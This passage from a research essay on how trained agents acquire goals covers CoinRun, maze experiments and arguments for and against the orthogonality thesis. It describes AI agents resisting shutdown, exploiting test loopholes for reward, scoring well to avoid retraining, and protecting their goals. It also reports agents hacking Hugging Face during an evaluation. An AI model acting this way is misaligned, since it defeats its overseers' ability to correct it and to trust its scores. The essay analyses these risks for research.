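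What the agent learns must therefore depend on something besides the reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier for the network to detect or that give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent can learn to keep going right without being able to recognize a coin.

Krakovna and Kramar use the set of goals compatible with training to argue that trained agents may resist being switched off. They assume that the agent learns a goal at random from this set, then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states reachable from there appeared in training, so swapping their rewards produces another goal in the set. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours continuing, provided the discount factor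 is high enough. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour continuing, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour continuing. For nine states, that is at least 90%.

The proof also requires rewards that are never negative, and Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying. The most questionable assumption is that the goal is chosen at random, because training might favour some goals in the set very strongly.

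### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured which goals training favours. They worked with coloured objects in small, randomly generated mazes, and each agent went through the following stages:

1. A new network trained with PPO for 3 million steps in mazes that contained one object, such as a blue diamond. Reaching the object earned 1, and every other step cost 0.1.
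2. In two-stage training, a copy of that agent trained for another 3 million steps with a different object, such as a red cross.
3. Without further training, the agent entered mazes containing two objects. Brown and Young recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither, in 100 mazes for each pair of objects.

The first stage had twelve possible objects: crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red and blue. The second stage used only the red and black ones. This produced 12 single-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that none of these agents had trained on.

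Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted chance that the agent chooses A is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If A scores 400 points more than B, the agent should choose A about ten times as often as B. Reaching neither object has a score of zero. The score for a feature, such as "red" or "cross", is the average score of all objects with that feature.

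When Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the favoured object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This was surprising because the training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross much preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect.

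Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither feature.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. For example, when an agent was trained on one red object and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Order therefore mattered for such goals, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

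They explain these patterns with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the rewarded object, *g*, to a fixed target, *T*, and similar objects rise with it. For any object *x*, their result can be written as

$$V_{\text{after}}(x)=V_{\text{before}}(x)+\big(T-V_{\text{before}}(g)\big)\,\frac{K(x,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

where *K* measures how similar two objects are to the network. Suppose *T* is 1 and every object starts at zero. With the similarities that Brown and Young estimated, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.63 and a red ring only 0.25.

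The same formula explains why a shared feature hinders learning about a new one. For an agent trained on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.42, so a second stage on the red cross needs to add only 0.58 to reach 1. For an agent trained on a blue ring, the red cross starts at −0.14, so the second stage has to add 1.14. The red diamond agent can already reach a red cross fairly reliably by its color, so the second stage teaches it less about crosses.

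Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. On one measure, it predicted the favoured object in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%, and one that used both stages but not their order was right in 87%. An agent's history therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the stages explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

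The mazes were tiny, and Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training run for each sequence of goals. Convolutional networks are known to prefer shape over colour, so other designs might favour different features. Still, the results count against both simple assumptions about learned goals. Agents with the same last reward ended up with different preferences, so the last reward did not fix the goal. The preferences were also far too regular to be random choices from the goals compatible with training.

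### Comparing motives by how well they fit selection

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, has put several competing predictions about advanced systems into one framework, the *behavioral selection model*. The model's central idea is that a motive is more likely to survive training if it causes behaviour that leads training to preserve or strengthen it. How easily training can arrive at the motive also matters.

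Consider a programming assistant whose reward depends on passing automatic tests, some of which have loopholes. Several motives could fit this training:

| Motive | Behaviour in training | Fit with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Earning reward | Writes good code, and uses loopholes when they pay | Very good |
| Writing code that works, as intended | Ignores loopholes | As good only if the tests have no loopholes |
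| Some unrelated long-term goal | Scores well in order to avoid being changed or replaced | Very good, if the system understands its situation |
| A collection of habits | Does whatever has earned reward in each kind of situation | Good on familiar tasks |

The model explains much of the dispute over Turner's essay. Training selects for behavior that earns reward, so it favors reward-seeking almost by definition, which is why Turner's critics expect it. But a collection of habits can earn nearly as much reward without representing reward at all, and training may reach it more easily. Once the loopholes are closed, the intended motive is no longer at a disadvantage, but the other motives can persist because they would then produce the same good code.

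Knowing which motives fit the selection process is therefore not enough to tell which one a system has. Pretraining can make some motives easier to reach than others, such as those of the humanlike characters that language models learn to imitate. Developers may also retrain or abandon a system that behaves badly, which selects for motives that produce good behaviour whenever the developers are looking.

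METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It inferred that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. A system would probably take an interest in the scoring system whether it wanted a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

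### Many behaviours or many goals

If reward doesn't determine an agent's final goal, success on a hundred rewards shows that training can produce a hundred behaviours, but not that it produced a hundred final goals. This is a serious gap in the argument from reinforcement learning. Each agent might have the rewarded outcome as its final goal, or a simpler substitute, or no goal beyond carrying out a set of habits. The agents might even all have the same final goal, since a hundred agents that sought only high reward would still behave differently if they were trained on different games.

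CoinRun also provides some support for the thesis. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies while heading for something nobody had chosen, so this ability did not depend on having the intended goal. Similarly, the performance of Brown and Young's agents often fell when the rewarded object changed but then recovered quickly, which suggests that they kept much of their ability to navigate. These results are some evidence against the view that competence will bring the right goal with it.

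But the separation is limited. Going right and collecting keys were both excellent ways to earn the training reward. An agent with a goal that conflicted with that reward, such as staying away from the end of the level, would have performed badly, and training would have changed it. A system could keep such a goal only if it understood its situation well enough to pursue the reward during training anyway. These results therefore show narrow agents combining skill with goals that resemble the training reward, which is a much smaller set than almost all goals.

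Unintended goals mostly count against the training reading, which requires that developers get the goal they chose. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels helped a great deal, but the researchers already knew which substitute goal they had to rule out. When developers don't know what other goals their rewards might produce, finding out adds to the work of training for the goal they want.

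The CoinRun result slightly supports the view that competence does not depend on goals, because it is the kind of accident that Armstrong thought might make goals more varied. But if unintended goals follow patterns as regular as those in Brown and Young's mazes, people may be able to predict these goals from a system's training history.

### How to test for a final goal

The simplest way to test which goal an agent has is to change its environment. A researcher lists goals that would explain the agent's behaviour in training, then builds a situation in which those goals would lead to different actions. The permeable wall, for example, distinguished "go to the wall" from "go right". Each test can rule out some explanations, but others will always remain, because more than one goal fits any finite set of results. A system might also behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested.

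A network's internal activity can provide another kind of evidence. A *probe* is a small model that predicts something, such as the coin's position, from this activity. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information but may not use it. Editing the network is more informative. If a researcher changes its representation of the coin's position and the agent heads for the new position, that representation helps guide the agent's behaviour. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues, who found circuits connected with motivation inside a maze-solving agent.

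The same method could help to identify reward-seeking. A researcher might change what a system believes its scorer rewards, while leaving its instructions alone. If the system's behaviour changes to match, it values the score either as a final goal or as a means to something else. To tell which, the researcher would also need a situation in which a high score no longer helps the system get anything else. The system's written reasoning is not enough to settle this, because it could write "I need a high score" in either case.

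Comparing agents with different training can show where a goal came from. Researchers could train copies of one network on different rewards and then on the same final reward, as Brown and Young did, or they could vary one part of the training data at a time. If the copies behave alike in training but differ in new situations, the difference must come from their training histories or from chance, and repeated runs can separate the two.

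For the largest systems, outsiders can rarely do any of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, partly to find out how the models' motives arose. Even with access, there may be too much evidence for people to read. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

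## Whether results from narrow agents carry over to general ones

Even if researchers ran all of these tests on small agents and found a hundred maze-solvers, each with a different final goal, a critic of the orthogonality thesis could accept the results and still expect superintelligent systems to end up with similar goals, because maze-solvers lack several things that might make goals change as capability grows.

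### What a game-player lacks

A DQN that plays Breakout estimates future points, but it has no concept of value and couldn't form the thought that breaking bricks is pointless. Such agents can't reflect on their goals, and nothing in their training rewarded the XLand agent or AdA for questioning the goals they received. They can't change themselves either, because the researchers control the weights and the reward from outside the simulation. Their worlds are also closed, so an XLand agent never discovers that a purple sphere is really something else, the way chemists discovered that water is a compound.

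Results from narrow agents can rule out the view that goals converge early, but not that they converge late. For example, on a scale of ten capability levels, game-players might occupy the first three and superintelligence the tenth. A reader might start with a 50% belief that goals never converge and a 5% belief, for each level, that convergence begins there. If experiments find no convergence at levels 1 to 3, the belief that goals never converge should rise to 0.5/0.85, or about 59%. Finding none up to level 9 would raise it to about 91%. But a reader who already expected convergence to begin at level 8 or later should learn nothing from the first three levels.

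Some theories of convergence can still be tested. If goals shift gradually as capability increases, a series of increasingly capable agents should show the beginning of the shift. A critic who expects a threshold instead should say in advance what causes it, because otherwise the critic could move it after every experiment.

### An engineering question

Nate Showell draws a different lesson from narrow agents in *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*. He starts with a particular goal and asks whether developers could realistically build a general intelligence that has it, rather than imagining a general intelligence and asking which goals it might have. This is close to the training reading, and Showell thinks the answer so far is no. Researchers have trained systems on narrow goals since the early days of reinforcement learning, and none has become fully general. For example,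 protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model only the board.

Showell accepts that language prediction has generalized further than most training objectives. But he says language models are still poor at understanding images and acting in physical environments, and uneven even on language tasks. He treats each failure as evidence, usually weak, that narrow training signals contain too little information to produce general ability. He allows that an enormous amount of computing might change this.

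Showell's claim about images is out of date. Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, and people routinely use them to read charts and photographs. This is only a partial answer to him, because the models improved when developers broadened the training data, not because predicting text had enabled them to interpret images. Physical action is harder to judge because robot systems such as *OMG* handle language and movement in separate components, so a success is weak evidence of what the language component could do alone.

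Showell is still right that abilities are uneven. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites early results from 2026 in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, despite impressive results in mathematics. But uneven abilities don't make a system narrow. One that proves theorems, writes software and drafts letters is much more general than a protein-folding model.

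Showell's evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He shows that narrow goals have been a poor source of general ability, but the training reading requires only that developers can combine narrow goals with general ability. They could train a system broadly first and give it a narrow goal afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues' accident with the reversed reward followed roughly this pattern, though with a much weaker model than today's.

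### Narrow goals or narrow worlds

A chess engine has a narrow goal, but its world is also narrow, so it would learn nothing about the weather even if its developers rewarded it for a thousand different chess objectives. Silver and colleagues' imaginary pebble collector has an equally narrow goal, but it acts in a world where pursuing that goal well might take many abilities.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the goals and the worlds independently. Researchers would train four groups of agents with the same network and computing power, then briefly train them all on unfamiliar tasks and measure how quickly they learned.

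| Training | Expected ability if narrow goals are the obstacle | Expected ability if narrow worlds are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One goal in one small world | Narrow | Narrow |
| Many goals in one small world | Broader | Narrow |
| One goal in many rich worlds | Narrow | Broad |
| Many goals in many rich worlds | Broad | Broad |

Most game-playing agents belong in the first row, while the XLand agent and AdA are closer to the last. Comparing only those two rows can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same difference.

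The experiment would need one more group of agents, because an agent's goal affects what it experiences. A pebble collector that finds a good beach may never leave it. Researchers could train a new agent on experience gathered by agents with many different goals, relabeled with the pebble reward. If the new agent became broadly capable, the original collector's problem was probably a lack of varied experience rather than too little information in the pebble reward.

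Language models are the closest existing case to an agent with one goal in a rich world, because pretraining applies a single objective to text about nearly everything. Their broad abilities suggest that narrow worlds are a large part of why other agents' abilities have stayed narrow. However, a language model gets feedback on every token during pretraining, while a pebble collector might wait an hour for its next reward. Showell could reasonably object that prediction provides a much richer signal than most narrow goals, so the experiment should also vary how often rewards arrive.

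### Goals that change with understanding

Even if developers can give a general system a narrow goal, that goal may change as the system becomes more intelligent. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the *diagonality thesis*, the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

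Taylor interprets the strong form as roughly a claim about the length of computer programs:

$$K(\text{agent})\approx K(\text{intelligence})+K(\text{goal})+\text{constant}$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program for each part. Taylor objects that a goal takes less extra code if it uses concepts the mind already has, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. The preference for shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes may be a small example of this.

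She also argues that intelligent agents' preferences should tend to become more consistent, because inconsistent preferences can leave an agent losing money for nothing. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Consistency restricts the form of a goal more than its content, since an agent can want paperclips perfectly consistently. A reply in the comments on Arbital's article makes the same point about excluding circular preferences.

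Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one in three chance of rain. Ben thinks the chance is one in two, but everything that happens in the rain matters half as much to him. If $U_r$ and $U_d$ are Ann's values for an action's results in rainy and dry weather, then

$$\tfrac13U_r+\tfrac23U_d=\tfrac43\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{U_r}{2}+\tfrac12U_d\right)$$

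The left side is Ann's expected value, and the bracket on the right is Ben's. Ann and Ben rank every action the same way, so they always make the same choices. Taylor thinks that if beliefs change with intelligence, and beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, values probably change too. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from consistency. It shows that an observer can't separate beliefs from values using choices alone, but an engineer might still separate them inside the machine, as in a planner with a replaceable reward function.

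Taylor's argument from *ontology*, an agent's account of what exists, is more persuasive. A goal has to be about something, and an agent may revise its ontology as it becomes more intelligent. A commenter on Arbital asks what a paperclip-maker would do on learning that static electricity can hold papers together. Its original goal may not determine whether a charged sheet counts as a paperclip. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate goals from an old ontology to a new one, and suspects that none exists.

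But agents with different goals could still settle such questions differently and revise their goals in many directions. Taylor's argument is therefore a better objection to the strong form, and to the independence reading, than to the claim that capable agents could have very different goals. She guesses that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, while a commenter suggests 60, but she says it is unclear what the number measures. Experiments with small agents provide little evidence on these questions, because nothing in their worlds requires them to revise what their goals are about.

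### Competition between goals

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace takes Taylor's argument further in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip-maker is a possible mind, but disputes which goals would survive if systems reflected on themselves, improved themselves and competed.

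A paperclip-maker in that situation would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Lumpenspace argues that rivals that value intelligence for its own sake would have an advantage because they would not have to do any of this, so selection should favour goals that involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open.

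Arbital's main answer to this kind of argument is that a paperclip-maker can do whatever is useful for making paperclips, including scientific research, without being curious. If studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an intelligent paperclip-maker can work this out and study it. Lumpenspace grants this but replies that it doesn't show the agent's motives would survive long competition.

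The outcome depends on how large the handicap is and whether it lasts. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. But if the handicap reduced growth by 5% in each of 100 rounds, the project would end up at 0.6% of its rival's size.

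A fixed demand on resources, such as storing a definition of "paperclip", becomes negligible as a system grows, but one that always takes the same share of resources does not. Christiano suggests that a demand of the second kind may arise if a powerful system constantly has to stop some of its internal processes from spreading to the detriment of its main goal. Nobody in the exchange has measured either kind of demand, and agents that can't copy or modify themselves don't help to measure them.

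Selection also doesn't have to favour intelligence. One commenter on the post points out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few very intelligent ones. Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

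Lumpenspace thinks the hardest objection is that one system might win early and eliminate its rivals, and replies that keeping control would still be very difficult. That is a good reason to think the winner would have to stay intelligent, but a weak reason to think it would stop wanting paperclips.

The post lists findings that would change lumpenspace's mind:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in ontology.
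- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals they have inherited.
- Agents that aim for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- One system locks in a narrow goal before selection can change it.

The first condition needs care because the CoinRun agent never seems to have adopted the goal it was trained on, which was reaching the coin. If a more capable agent also ignored the coin, that wouldn't show that intelligence had changed its goal. The third condition is the easiest to test experimentally. Researchers could give competing agents equal computing power in a complex simulated world, let the successful ones make altered copies of themselves, and record which goals spread.

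### Selection for usefulness

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also appeals to selection, but predicts that it will favour submissive AI systems over ones that seek power, because users and developers keep the systems that are useful to them. Equally intelligent systems could therefore end up with different goals depending on whether they are selected as products in a market or as rivals in an open struggle.

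Heylighen also objects to the idea of a powerful agent with a single goal, because he thinks intelligent agents need many different values to decide what deserves attention. A chess game with about 30 possible moves a turn has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences over 60 turns, far too many to examine. The real world has far more possibilities, and a paperclip-maker trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, sunspots, software bugs and endless other things. Heylighen thinks language models learn such values from human writing, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

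AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general version of this objection. Trained only to win, it learned which moves were worth examining, so a single reward can train an agent to recognize what is relevant, at least in a closed world. Heylighen could fairly reply that an open world might require much more, but he would need separate evidence for that. His conclusion about language models also assumes that the values they absorb keep guiding them after further training, and Ziegler and colleagues' reversed reward shows that those values can stop guiding them.

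### Reasons for a goal to stay the same

Arbital also gives a reason to expect intelligent agents to protect their goals, a property called *reflective stability*. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and he knows what he would do after taking it. A paperclip-maker would likewise refuse to be changed to care about something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

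Beliefs are more open to correction than goals. If an agent that wants paperclips thinks the sky is green, it can see why a sensor reading might correct that belief. But learning more about the sky gives it no reason, judged by its current goal, to want fewer paperclips.

The argument applies best to an agent that can predict how a change would affect it and prevent that change, but a network in training usually can't stop the algorithm from adjusting its weights. A commenter on Arbital adds that an agent trying to keep its goal may not be able to become arbitrarily powerful. Christiano sees some chance that only certain goals can stay stable in powerful real systems, perhaps those that concern the agent's own sensory input. This would be bad for people if caring about humans were among the goals that can't stay stable.

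Arbital's best examples of stable goals are mathematical designs for agents that can reflect on themselves and build successors with the same goal. These designs leave the choice of goal open. But as of early 2017, the most advanced needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the time were exactly $2^{2^n}$, it would rise from about four billion steps at *n* = 5 to 18 quintillion at *n* = 6. Extrapolating from existing game-playing agents is risky because they can't reflect on themselves. The mathematical designs can, but extrapolating from them is also risky because they are far too slow to build.

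Dung considers the argument that superintelligent minds would converge on moral goals because there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. Dung accepts the last premise for the sake of argument, but says it concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A machine might write excellent ethics papers and still turn people into paperclips. Philosophers who hold the premise would say that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but it would be just as dangerous.

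However, people do seem to revise their final goals after reflection. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is not very convincing, since some people have starved themselves to death for a cause. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ, is more plausible, but it makes human experience a weaker guide to what AI systems will do.

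### Learning from experience again

Experiments on agents trained from scratch would become more relevant if developers started to train general systems the same way. David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. They also say that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

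Silver and Sutton's plan, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, relies on agents that would use world models to predict the results of their actions and would keep learning for months or years. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build such a system. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion without an established commercial product. In September, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company uses the same methods as DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

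This investment shows that the idea has serious backers, but it isn't evidence that the idea will work. The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can achieve a great deal.

If Silver and Sutton are right, the goals of general agents may depend less on the characters in human text and more on the rewards developers choose. Results such as DreamerV3's would then come from a system more similar to the most capable ones. Alien goals might no longer be at the disadvantage they have in a model trained on human writing, although sparse rewards and badly matched networks would still make learning harder.

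Most of the small experiments also leave out continual learning. Researchers usually finish training an agent before they test what it pursues. An agent that learned for years could keep changing its goals, and might learn to influence the experiences and rewards that shape them. Brown and Young's agents, which kept traces of early goals through later training, are better evidence about such an agent than one trained once on a single reward.

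Agents might not return entirely to learning from experience. The word "mostly" allows for some human data, and an agent that acts in the real world will meet people and read what they write. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector would have to learn a great deal about human values to persuade people to help it, even if it never came to share those values. Developers could test whether it came to share them by training several such agents on the same reward, stopping the training at different levels of ability, and comparing what the agents pursue when human interests conflict with collecting pebbles.
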